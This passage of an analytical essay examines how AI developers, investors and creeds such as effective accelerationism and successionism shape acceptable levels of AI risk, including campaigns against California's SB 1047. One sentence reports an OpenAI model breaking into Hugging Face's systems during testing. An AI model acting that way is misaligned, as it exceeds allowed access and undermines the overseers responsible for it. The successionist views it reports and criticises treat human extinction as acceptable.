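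Giving more weight to the future lowers Jones's limit from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite consumption at γ = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. One assumption about medicine can change the limit so much that none of these figures is a safe guide to how much risk a company should take.

### Risks to people who never agreed

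In both models, one decision-maker weighs gains and losses on behalf of everyone. Häggström compares this to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but by Häggström's account OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk.

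The objection is especially strong against a taste for upheaval. New medicines would help at least some of the people who bear the danger, but only those who enjoy seeing institutions fall would get satisfaction from it. For the executive with D = 4, four of the five units of gain are private. Someone deciding purely for the public would accept at most a 1% risk. The executive would accept up to 5%, and the public would bear the additional risk for the executive's satisfaction. The same objection applies to a founder who counts a personal fortune as part of B.

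Self-interest can also raise the limit by shrinking L. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more. It adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce the danger. For example, if a selfish developer's limit is 10%, a technique that cuts a system's risk from 12% to 9% leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld.

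Getting everyone's permission is impossible in practice, and Häggström accepts that a medical standard of consent, with a right to refuse, would let any one person veto any large project. He instead wants consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Aaronson replies that one could equally ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars or the internet, and what right anyone has to take AI away now. His examples are good precedents for causing upheaval without permission, but they give little support for risking everyone's life.

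A more serious reply is that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if AI kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching AI would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

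That limit depends on the promised 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. It also applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, some delay is often best, typically months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach a capable system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also finds that people's interests conflict, because those who are old, sick or poor gain more from speed than those who are young and comfortable.

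Bostrom counts only people alive today. Häggström cites an older estimate of Bostrom's that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, more than a million times the present population. Including them in L would drastically lower the acceptable risk, unless AI also protected or lengthened their lives. On LessWrong, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless called the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

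The death count can also be used to work out when a delay would save lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of those alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would need to cut it by only 0.03 points. A leader who hurries to save lives should welcome any pause that would save more lives on average than it would lose.

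## Creeds that treat speed and upheaval as good

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose supporters regard almost any slowdown in AI as a mistake. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name is a response to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members who fear an AI catastrophe.

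Critics often group e/acc with the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism and with successionism. The three share some supporters but favor speed for different reasons, few of which amount to disruption-seeking.

### The argument from physics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the movement's reasoning two months after the announcement. (Bayeslord is also a pseudonym.) The argument has five main steps:

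1. Matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and help it persist and replicate. The idea, called dissipative adaptation, comes from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, are exponentially more probable. Evolution is one result.
3. Intelligence helps organisms find more resources. Companies and nations act like larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of them.
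4. Regulators cannot predict such a complex system well enough to steer it, and they slow its adaptation when they suppress variety.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and help intelligence grow as fast as possible, whether or not it is biological.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, places the principle in the first two steps at the core of the movement. Verdon and his co-author derive it from results such as the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of its exact reverse:

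P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times likelier than its reverse. This is why a dropped egg breaks but a broken egg never reassembles. The theorem does not compare two different futures, such as fast and slow AI development. Which of those happens also depends on the obstacles to each. Diamond is less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions, for example, but a diamond ring will not turn into graphite in anyone's lifetime.

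Even if physics did favor fast AI development, the fifth step would not follow, because the first four steps describe what happens and the fifth is a recommendation. To connect them, Verdon needs the further premise that whatever thermodynamics favors is good. A reader made this point in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her body to nourish younger life. A defender could answer that the cancer is bad because it kills someone who might help life spread. But that answer relies on valuing life, which could equally be a reason to slow AI down to protect people alive now.

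Verdon defended the fifth step in a 2026 interview for the podcast Manifold. He said that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will persist. He would rather measure persistence directly, by how much energy a civilization captures and uses. He reasonably objects that making pleasure the goal could justify a life of drugs and virtual reality. But physics does not identify energy use as good either. Choosing it as the measure is a moral judgment, and a planet of machines that feel nothing could score higher on it than a happy human civilization.

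Verdon also said that people lack the power to stop progress, and that without his movement the outcome would have been bad. Both could be true if progress is certain over centuries but not in any one decade. But then a few years' delay would make almost no difference to the universe, so the reason to hurry has to be concern for particular countries, companies or people. His slogan for that concern is "accelerate or die", meaning that anyone who stands still will lose out to those who keep moving.

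The fourth step, about variety, has better mathematical support. It relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that grow 10% a year and half of firms that do not grow. Average growth is 5%, but the fast firms soon make up more of the economy, so the average rises by about 0.25 percentage points in the first year. If the two halves grow at 6% and 4% instead, the average rises by only about 0.01 points. Rules that make every firm behave alike can therefore slow the rise in average growth.

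However, the firms in this example fail separately, whereas if an AI failure killed everyone, no other firm would be left to take over. Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosted the interview, suggested that people who fear AI would accept plenty of variety if they could limit the chance of it going very badly for humans. Verdon replied that this is impossible because disruptive innovations also come from rare, unpredictable events. He has a point about research, where nobody knows in advance which odd idea will work. But crash tests keep dangerous cars off the road without preventing anyone from designing a better one.

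### The argument that caution concentrates power

Verdon also makes a political argument that does not depend on the physics. In the Manifold interview, he and Hsu reasoned that preventing dangerous AI would mean stopping every laboratory in the world, because a single holdout such as Singapore could build it and win. They thought only something like a world government could do that, and its officials could use the only advanced AI to control everyone else. Even if the first officials meant well, the position would attract people who wanted power, and whoever took over that one institution would control everything. Verdon prefers open-source software and many competing companies, so that nobody gets far ahead.

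His example was that week's dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the company's newest models. In his view, a safety-minded company had built an unusually powerful tool and then "lost control of their own model" to officials it disagreed with. The episode supports his claim that governments want control of such systems. It also shows that one national government can restrict a leading model, which weakens the claim that caution requires a world government.

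Many people share Verdon's fear of a monopoly. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran nine online polls for his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Respondents chose between letting a single body have highly advanced AI ten years before anyone else and delaying it for everyone by ten years. Most chose the delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small, and Buterin's followers are hardly typical of the public. The results also only partly support Verdon, who thinks a long delay would require a monopoly.

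The argument is also much weaker against caution at a single company. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, which did not require a world government. Verdon could answer that slower companies lose to faster ones, but that argument is about competition and has little to do with concentrated power.

He told Manifold that he once wanted no centralization at all but now thinks some balance is necessary. He would accept a few simple top-down controls, like a central bank setting one interest rate, but thinks it is best to have no regulation until people understand the technology better. He also has a financial interest in the outcome, because his company, Extropic, is developing energy-efficient computers for AI. He acknowledged a bias toward that approach.

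### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave e/acc one of its most prominent endorsements. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints". Andreessen argues that everything good depends on economic growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He adds that the public gets most of the benefit, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces.

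Andreessen writes that any slowdown of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The first claim is plausible if AI leads to new cures. But he counts only the deaths that delay would cause, and gives no estimate of how many people a rushed system might kill. By the earlier calculation, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save more lives on average than a year's delay would lose. And if withholding a machine that would have saved someone is murder, then releasing a machine that kills someone seems to be murder too when longer testing would have exposed the fault.

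Andreessen also names "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as labels for a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. But technology companies have departments called "trust and safety", and an executive who took the list literally might distrust the employees whose job is to recommend a delay.

Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputes Andreessen's claims that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one, and that its supporters are not utopians. Meyer's description fits the manifesto better than Andreessen's does, because Andreessen lists socialism, central planning and bureaucracy as enemies and looks forward to a population of 50 billion with energy too cheap to meter.

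### Nick Land's older accelerationism

Verdon and Andreessen both borrow from the British philosopher Nick Land, who began writing about runaway technology and capitalism in the 1990s. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits him with emphasizing that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. But Land did not promise that the machine would benefit anyone, and he wrote in his essay *Meltdown* that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

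Andreessen turns this into a promise that "all the machines work for us". Verdon's view lies between Land's and Andreessen's. He agrees with Land that capitalism works like an AI algorithm and does not insist that the future belong to humans, but he hopes AI will give people longer and healthier lives.

Some white supremacists use "accelerationism" to mean violence intended to hasten the collapse of society, which neither Verdon nor Andreessen advocates. When Verdon announced his movement, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that the term had become "just a buzzword". It is therefore hard to tell from a founder's use of the word which of these ideas, if any, the founder believes.

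### Successionism

The best-known dispute about successionism was between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that people should not hold it back. When Musk objected, Page accused him of "speciesism", an unfair preference for his own species. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the exchange to 2015. Some accounts date it to 2017, probably because the physicist Max Tegmark described it in a book that year. Musk has given the argument as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI, so Page's view helped inspire a rival company that promised to be more careful.

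Some AI researchers have long compared intelligent machines to children. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical essay, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed such machines as "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, makes a similar comparison. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer David A. Price gave that name to Sutton and others with this outlook. Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison is a poor argument against all control, because societies do restrain grown children who threaten other people.

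Sutton thinks something of value could survive human extinction. He says in *Can Humanity Survive AI* that "the light of humanity" can continue "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, replied in the same article that Page and Sutton were "playing dice" with humanity.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI to succeed humanity only if it is a "worthy successor", one so far beyond humans in moral value that people would want it to take over. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether people should cling to the torch if AI could spread the flame much further.

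The Vox writer, who attended the event and opposes the idea, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist can answer that AIs would be valuable to themselves too, but this answer works only if the AIs are conscious. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the danger of unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones would outcompete them, but offers no evidence for this. If that prediction is wrong, consciousness would end with humanity, a disaster by Faggella's standard as well.

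In the earlier model of acceptable risk, successionism reduces L, the loss if things go wrong. Suppose the cautious executive, with B = 1 and L = 99, comes to believe that AIs would preserve 90% of the value otherwise lost. L falls to 9.9, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 1% to 9.2%, well above the limit for the executive who wants upheaval. But if only half of the possible disasters would leave such AIs behind, L averages about 54 and the limit is 1.8%. A successionist who would accept any AI as an heir is therefore much more dangerous than one who shares Faggella's condition.

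It is unclear how many developers hold such views. Price called successionism a "niche position", while Vox says it is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, and a researcher at a major AI company told a reporter afterward that he would be "okay with it" if humans did not survive. But some guests attended in order to disagree, including Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Attendance is therefore evidence that the idea interests some people in the industry, but not of what share of them believe it.

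Price and Vox could both be right if the believers are few but prominent. As Jasmine Sun told Qureshi, so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs matter more than usual. The headline of Landymore's summary of Price's essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, has less support. Sutton states his view openly, and being at peace with extinction is different from hoping for it.

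### Which creeds value upheaval itself

The table compares why supporters of each creed welcome upheaval and whether they insist on human survival.

| Creed | What supporters value most | Why they welcome upheaval | Must humanity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | Growth of intelligence and energy use | Variety helps civilization adapt | No, though Verdon hopes people will benefit |
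| Andreessen's techno-optimism | Material abundance for people | Better products and ideas replace worse ones | Yes |
| Land's accelerationism | The runaway process itself, on a common reading | The upheaval is part of the process | No |
| Successionism | Minds of greater worth, whatever they are made of | Only if it leads to such minds | No |

Land comes closest to disruption-seeking, whereas Verdon wants upheaval for what he thinks it produces. Verdon told Manifold that he detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, because the weapons are "pure chaos" while intelligence creates order. Someone who enjoyed destruction would have no reason to draw that distinction. His writing resembles the Need for Chaos scale answers of people who want to rebuild institutions more than those of people who want to destroy beautiful things.

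His theory could still make him act like someone who wants upheaval for its own sake. He thinks stable, centrally managed institutions slowly decay, which leaves little room for quiet reform. An executive who shares that belief will see almost any rule meant to keep things steady as a threat to progress.

Andreessen's manifesto mostly promises benefits, but he also lists "risk" and "leaps into the unknown" among his values, and celebrates adventure and rebellion against the status quo. The Italian Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who glorified speed and war, wrote in his 1909 manifesto that poetry must be a violent assault on the unknown, and Andreessen adapts the line to technology. These passages suggest a love of excitement and struggle, which is closer to sensation seeking than to a wish for ruin. They are also rhetoric, and people often write more boldly than they act.

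### Buterin's defensive alternative

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin agrees with much of e/acc. He thinks American regulators approve drugs too slowly, and that delaying all technology by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he does not think markets alone will produce the right technologies. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

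He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. It aims to develop protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. His examples include rapid vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure phones, and social media tools that help users spot false claims. A supporter of d/acc would, for instance, want cheap tests and better air filters in place before AI made it easier to design a dangerous virus.

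Buterin also doubts Verdon's hope that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Ethereum depends on several independent programs so that no single one controls the network. One of them, Prysm, once had a share above 70%, which fell below 45% only after community members worked to reduce it. Buterin expects a balance between superintelligent AIs to be harder to maintain, since a system that improves itself could pull ahead quickly. He also fears that humans would end up as the AIs' pets even if the balance held.

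Buterin's own solution is for people to merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds. The technology for this may arrive much later than superintelligence, and defensive technology may also come too late. People had decades to clean up smog after it appeared, but Buterin acknowledges that a superintelligent AI that turned against them might leave no survivors.

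80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on global risks, noted that both Andreessen and an account devoted to warnings about AI extinction had shared the essay approvingly. Opposing sides can agree on d/acc more easily because it gives developers a direction for research but no rule for deciding when a particular system is safe enough to release.

### Influence on AI companies

Several powerful people have associated themselves with e/acc. Vox reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Extropic. The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan also invested. Investing is stronger evidence of commitment than using the label, but an investor might back Extropic's more efficient AI computers just for profit.

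Sam Altman once wrote to Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me." This may have been banter. Even if Altman meant it, he was boasting about speed, and a competitive executive with no interest in upheaval could make the same boast. The remark is too ambiguous to explain any decision at OpenAI.

Verdon's most provocative posts are weak evidence of what he wants. He told Manifold that he created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" and deliberately took the opposite extreme from the prevailing concern about AI safety, because nuanced posts get little attention. Some readers may still have taken the posts at face value.

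Verdon judges the movement's success mainly by its political results. "We won, right? At least for now," he said in the same interview about the effort to prevent heavy regulation of AI. He also described Musk's plans for SpaceX as "straight up e/acc gospel". He offered no evidence that his ideas had caused either the political win or Musk's plans, and he conceded that politics might be shifting back.

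By 2026 the movement had become an established side in the debate. In April, Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), in which Verdon and Buterin argued over whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. But the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year went against the movement's call for speed.

No public document or testimony appears to connect a particular safety decision at a frontier developer to e/acc, Andreessen's manifesto or successionism. Verdon has an obvious interest in claiming such influence, but he did not name a test that a company shortened or a release it brought forward because of his ideas. The evidence does show that influential people heard these arguments and that some approved. To show that the arguments changed a decision, a critic would need evidence such as a message in which an executive gave one of these beliefs as a reason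 to overrule safety staff.

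## What investors reward in founders and ask of lawmakers

Investors choose which founders to fund, and they try to influence the laws those founders must follow. If they prefer founders who like upheaval, AI companies could end up with more such leaders than other businesses do, even if none of those leaders has read accelerationist writing.

### Rule-breaking at Y Combinator

Y Combinator gives new companies money and advice in return for shares. In *What We Look for in Founders*, its co-founder Paul Graham (2010) listed five qualities: determination, flexibility, imagination, "naughtiness" and friendship between co-founders. He used "naughtiness" to mean that successful founders are usually good people who care about the big moral questions but not about propriety: "They delight in breaking rules, but not rules that matter." He ranked determination first and thought naughtiness might be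 redundant because imagination could already imply it.

Y Combinator built this preference into its application form. The partners asked Sam Altman, whose startup Loopt they had funded, which question would help them find more people like him. Altman suggested asking applicants about a time they had "hacked", or beaten, a system to their advantage. Graham called it one of the questions his team paid most attention to.

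Y Combinator's application question about beating a system favored people who enjoy getting around rules. That taste resembles disinhibition, the part of sensation seeking most closely connected with breaking norms. An applicant who had found a loophole in an airline's fares would have a good answer, while an equally able applicant who had always paid the listed price would not. But beating a system is different from wanting it to collapse, since a fare loophole is useful only while the airline keeps flying.

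Graham's qualification excludes people who break rules that protect others from serious harm, so a founder who faked a safety test would fail his standard. But founders decide for themselves which rules matter, often before anyone can know. A rule that requires two more weeks of testing looks like a formality if the system turns out to be safe, and like the company's most important rule if it doesn't. A founder who has correctly dismissed many silly rules may be too quick to dismiss a safety rule as well.

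The essay describes what Y Combinator's partners wanted, but it does not compare the founders they accepted with those they rejected. It also dates from a time when a typical applicant was building a website. By June 2024, about half of the companies Y Combinator supported were AI-related, according to a Politico report quoted by Geek News Central (2024), though few of them train frontier models. Altman is the main connection between the application question and a frontier developer, and only the record of his decisions at OpenAI can show whether a liking for beating systems affected them.

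### Why venture funds prefer gambles

A venture fund can favor dangerous projects even if nobody at the fund wants upheaval. Suppose a safe project returns 1.5 times the investment for certain, while a risky one has a 5% chance of returning 40 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, for an average of 2 times. A person putting all their savings into one project might sensibly choose the safe one, but a fund can invest in many. With equal investments in 100 independent risky projects, it has less than a 1% chance of finding no winner and about a three-in-four chance of earning more than it would from 100 safe ones.

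Now suppose the risky project also has a 5% chance of costing outsiders 30, perhaps because criminals use the product to rob people. That average cost of 1.5 leaves the project worth only 0.5 to everyone combined, less than the 1 unit invested. The fund still prefers the risky project because its own return is unchanged and it can't lose more than its stake.

Spreading money over many projects protects the fund but not outsiders. Among 100 risky projects, about five would cause the harm. Compared with 100 safe projects, on average the fund would gain 50 and outsiders would lose 150.

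The same incentive affects which founders investors choose. Suppose a careful founder would spend 0.3 on tests that remove the danger completely, and a careless founder would skip them.

| Project | Average return to the fund | Average cost to outsiders | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Risky project, careful founder | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Risky project, careless founder | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

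The careless founder earns the fund more, even though the careful one is best for the public. An investor who compared only past returns might learn to prefer careless founders without considering safety.

Making the fund pay for part of the damage would change its choice. If it had to pay more than a fifth, the careful founder would become the better investment, and above a third, even the safe project would be a better investment than the careless founder. In practice, the law usually makes the company pay, not its shareholders. A startup that has already failed has little money, so its investors lose only what they put in. Liability works better against a rich company, whose investors have profits to lose.

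The example has limits. A safety failure can ruin a company's reputation and with it the investment, so real funds have some reason to care about safety. Diversification also can't protect investors from an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. And the fund in the example seeks a small chance of a huge return, whatever the product. A cancer drug with a 5% chance of success would attract it just as much as an AI system that threatened to put millions of people out of work.

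### Studies of founders

Researchers disagree about whether founders take more risks than other people in business. Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth combined earlier studies in a 2001 meta-analysis and found that entrepreneurs were more willing to take risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who wanted their companies to grow rather than just provide a family income. In 2004, John Miner and Nambury Raju added 14 studies that inferred attitudes to risk from how people completed unfinished sentences. Those studies suggested the opposite, and Miner and Raju concluded that the question was still open. Stewart and Roth stood by their result and replied that the added data were of poor quality.

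A third meta-analysis suggests that risk-taking matters more for starting a company than for running one well. In 2010, Hao Zhao, Scott Seibert and G. T. Lumpkin combined 60 studies of more than 15,000 people. People more willing to take risks were more likely to intend to start a business, but risk-taking had no clear relationship with how well a business performed.

Stewart and Roth's finding about growth is the most relevant to AI companies, which aim to grow very fast. But this research mostly concerns risks to the founder's own money and career. A person might risk their savings on a startup but refuse to endanger strangers, so even a large difference in risk-taking would be weak evidence about safety decisions.

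The best support for Graham's view of founders comes from *Smart and Illicit* (2017), by the economists Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein. They used an American survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 people aged 14 to 22 and followed them for decades. They separated owners of incorporated businesses from other self-employed people, because incorporation is more common among ambitious ventures. In 1980, the survey had asked participants about skipping school, shoplifting, drug use and similar behavior. Those who later ran incorporated businesses had scored higher on aptitude tests as teenagers and broken more rules. This combination helped predict who would become an entrepreneur and who would earn more from it.

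The design is strong because participants described their behavior long before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. However, the findings apply only loosely to AI companies, since many incorporated businesses are ordinary ones, such as building firms and medical practices. Teenage shoplifting is also weak evidence of a desire to disrupt an industry, because teenagers shoplift for many other reasons.

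Paul McCarthy and colleagues studied founders closer to the AI industry in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* and linked success with a love of variety and novelty. They estimated personality from the language of founders' Twitter posts, and counted a startup as successful if it was bought by another company, bought one itself, or listed its shares. Successful founders also came across as less modest and more energetic. But a Twitter account shows how someone wants to appear. Guillaume Verdon, for instance, deliberately made his Beff Jezos persona more extreme than he was. The measure of success also doesn't account for harm to outsiders, so a startup that sold for a high price after a disastrous product launch would count as a success.

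For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs and compared them with other groups, including campaign donors. The entrepreneurs favored redistribution, liberal social policies and free trade but were conservative about regulation, a combination of views that few other wealthy people hold. The researchers attributed it partly to values the entrepreneurs share, not just to their financial interests.

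The survey predates ChatGPT and covers technology companies in general, so AI founders may have different views. Still, it offers a simpler explanation for why many of them resist AI rules, which is that they want the government to interfere less with companies. Someone who wants that and also wants the rich taxed more is asking for different policies, with no evident wish to see institutions fall.

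None of these studies shows that investors choose founders who want upheaval over equally able ones who don't. An accelerator could test this by comparing past applicants who had similar skills and ideas but gave different answers to questions about rules and disruption. Y Combinator has asked such a question for more than 15 years, so it may already have much of the data.

### The campaign against SB 1047

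In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have put some safety decisions under state law. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. For a first violation, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10% of what the developer had spent on the model's computing power, rising to 30% for each later violation.

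Investors were among the bill's most active opponents. Y Combinator published a letter, signed by the founders of more than 140 AI startups, warning that the bill could drive AI talent out of California. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against it for months, and its general partner Anjney Midha (2024) urged listeners of *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* to call their state representatives and ask them to vote no.

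Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and argued that the law should instead punish people who misuse AI. He compared the bill to making carmakers pay for every accident in a car its driver had modified. The comparison is reasonable when a developer could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse. But a criminal who uses AI to cause thousands of deaths cannot compensate the victims, and some accidents involve no criminal. Midha also called the fear of AI systems acting dangerously on their own "largely science fiction", but two years later an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's testing.

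Zero liability is also what makes the careless founder the best investment in the venture example. A fund interested only in money would therefore have opposed the bill, regardless of its views on upheaval.

In a letter to Wiener that August, a16z (2024) disclosed that funds it managed had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, and set out a long list of objections. The main ones were:

- The $100 million limit would soon cover startups as well as large companies, because training costs were rising quickly. The bill could also cover people who modified a large model, at any cost.
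- The rules on shutting models down would favor companies that keep their models private over those that release them openly for others to use and modify.
- The bill would push developers out of California while Chinese companies were catching up.
- Existing laws already prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

A letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats shared investors' concern about open models. It argued that openness helps small firms compete and warned that the bill threatened openness. The claim about startups was harder to support at the time. To show how quickly the bill's reach would spread, a16z pointed to three existing models that had probably passed one of its computing thresholds, but those models came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Existing laws against bioweapons apply mainly after someone has broken them, whereas Wiener wanted developers to check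 for the danger beforehand.

Some of the campaign's claims were misleading. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *Lies and deception* that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which its text distinguished from certainty, and that lawmakers later lowered the standard to reasonable care. A startup letter claimed that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

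In its letter, a16z defended the jail claim by noting that developers would have to certify their assessment of a model's risks under penalty of perjury. But it also acknowledged that perjury must be willful, so a founder who honestly overlooked a danger would not be guilty of it. Its argument about vagueness was better. An honest executive might not know which unlikely disasters to include, and lawyers would probably advise listing them all, which would make the document less useful.

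Both investors also presented the bill as a way for the largest AI companies to keep out small competitors. Transformer pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it and that many opposed it.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It is impossible to tell from the campaign whether a16z acted from conviction or financial interest, because both favored the same outcome. Marc Andreessen had defended rapid AI development in his manifesto a year earlier, so the conviction may well have been sincere. The letter does not argue for upheaval, but its writers wanted to persuade a senator and would have had little reason to make that argument.

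### Leading the Future

A year later, Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz became the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch in August 2025 that the network had $100 million, would support friendly politicians in both parties, and would oppose those it regarded as holding AI back.

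Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, counts $80.8 million in donations to the network. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93% of the money. The network had announced a larger total, more than $140 million, by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure may include pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

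Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its supporters reasonably argue that a company should not have to follow dozens of different rulebooks. But a national standard could be strict or lenient, and Leading the Future has worked against candidates who want stricter rules. Such rules affect how much freedom a chief executive has, because a company's leaders decide whether to run any test the law does not require.

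The network's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. It spent more than $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their political spending.

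The network also did badly in the November general election. It spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race, backing the Republican, Darline Graham, with an estimated $4.1 million to $5.2 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Graham lost by 51.1% to 46.7% to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Montana, another Republican, whom the network had backed with $590,000, conceded. The network did better in Florida, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his seat with its help.

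Most of the network's general election money went to safer races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the vote that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. He reported that observers saw this as a reaction to public hostility toward data centers and AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes the wider strategy of giving relatively small sums to near-certain winners, which earns their goodwill and makes a committee look successful. A committee's high win rate is therefore poor evidence of its influence.

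Andreessen and Horowitz made their fortunes from risky startups, yet the network they funded mostly avoided close elections. Incentives explain this better than a general love of risk. A fund that backs a failed startup loses only its stake, but a network that spends heavily against a politician who wins anyway may make a powerful enemy.

Brockman also became more cautious. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in total, but they never gave the second half. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he wrote to OpenAI staff in June that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the network had become. He had said he gave the money in a personal capacity and did not agree with all of the network's spending. OpenAI said no outside political group represented its views. By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics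 was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

### Funders who backed caution

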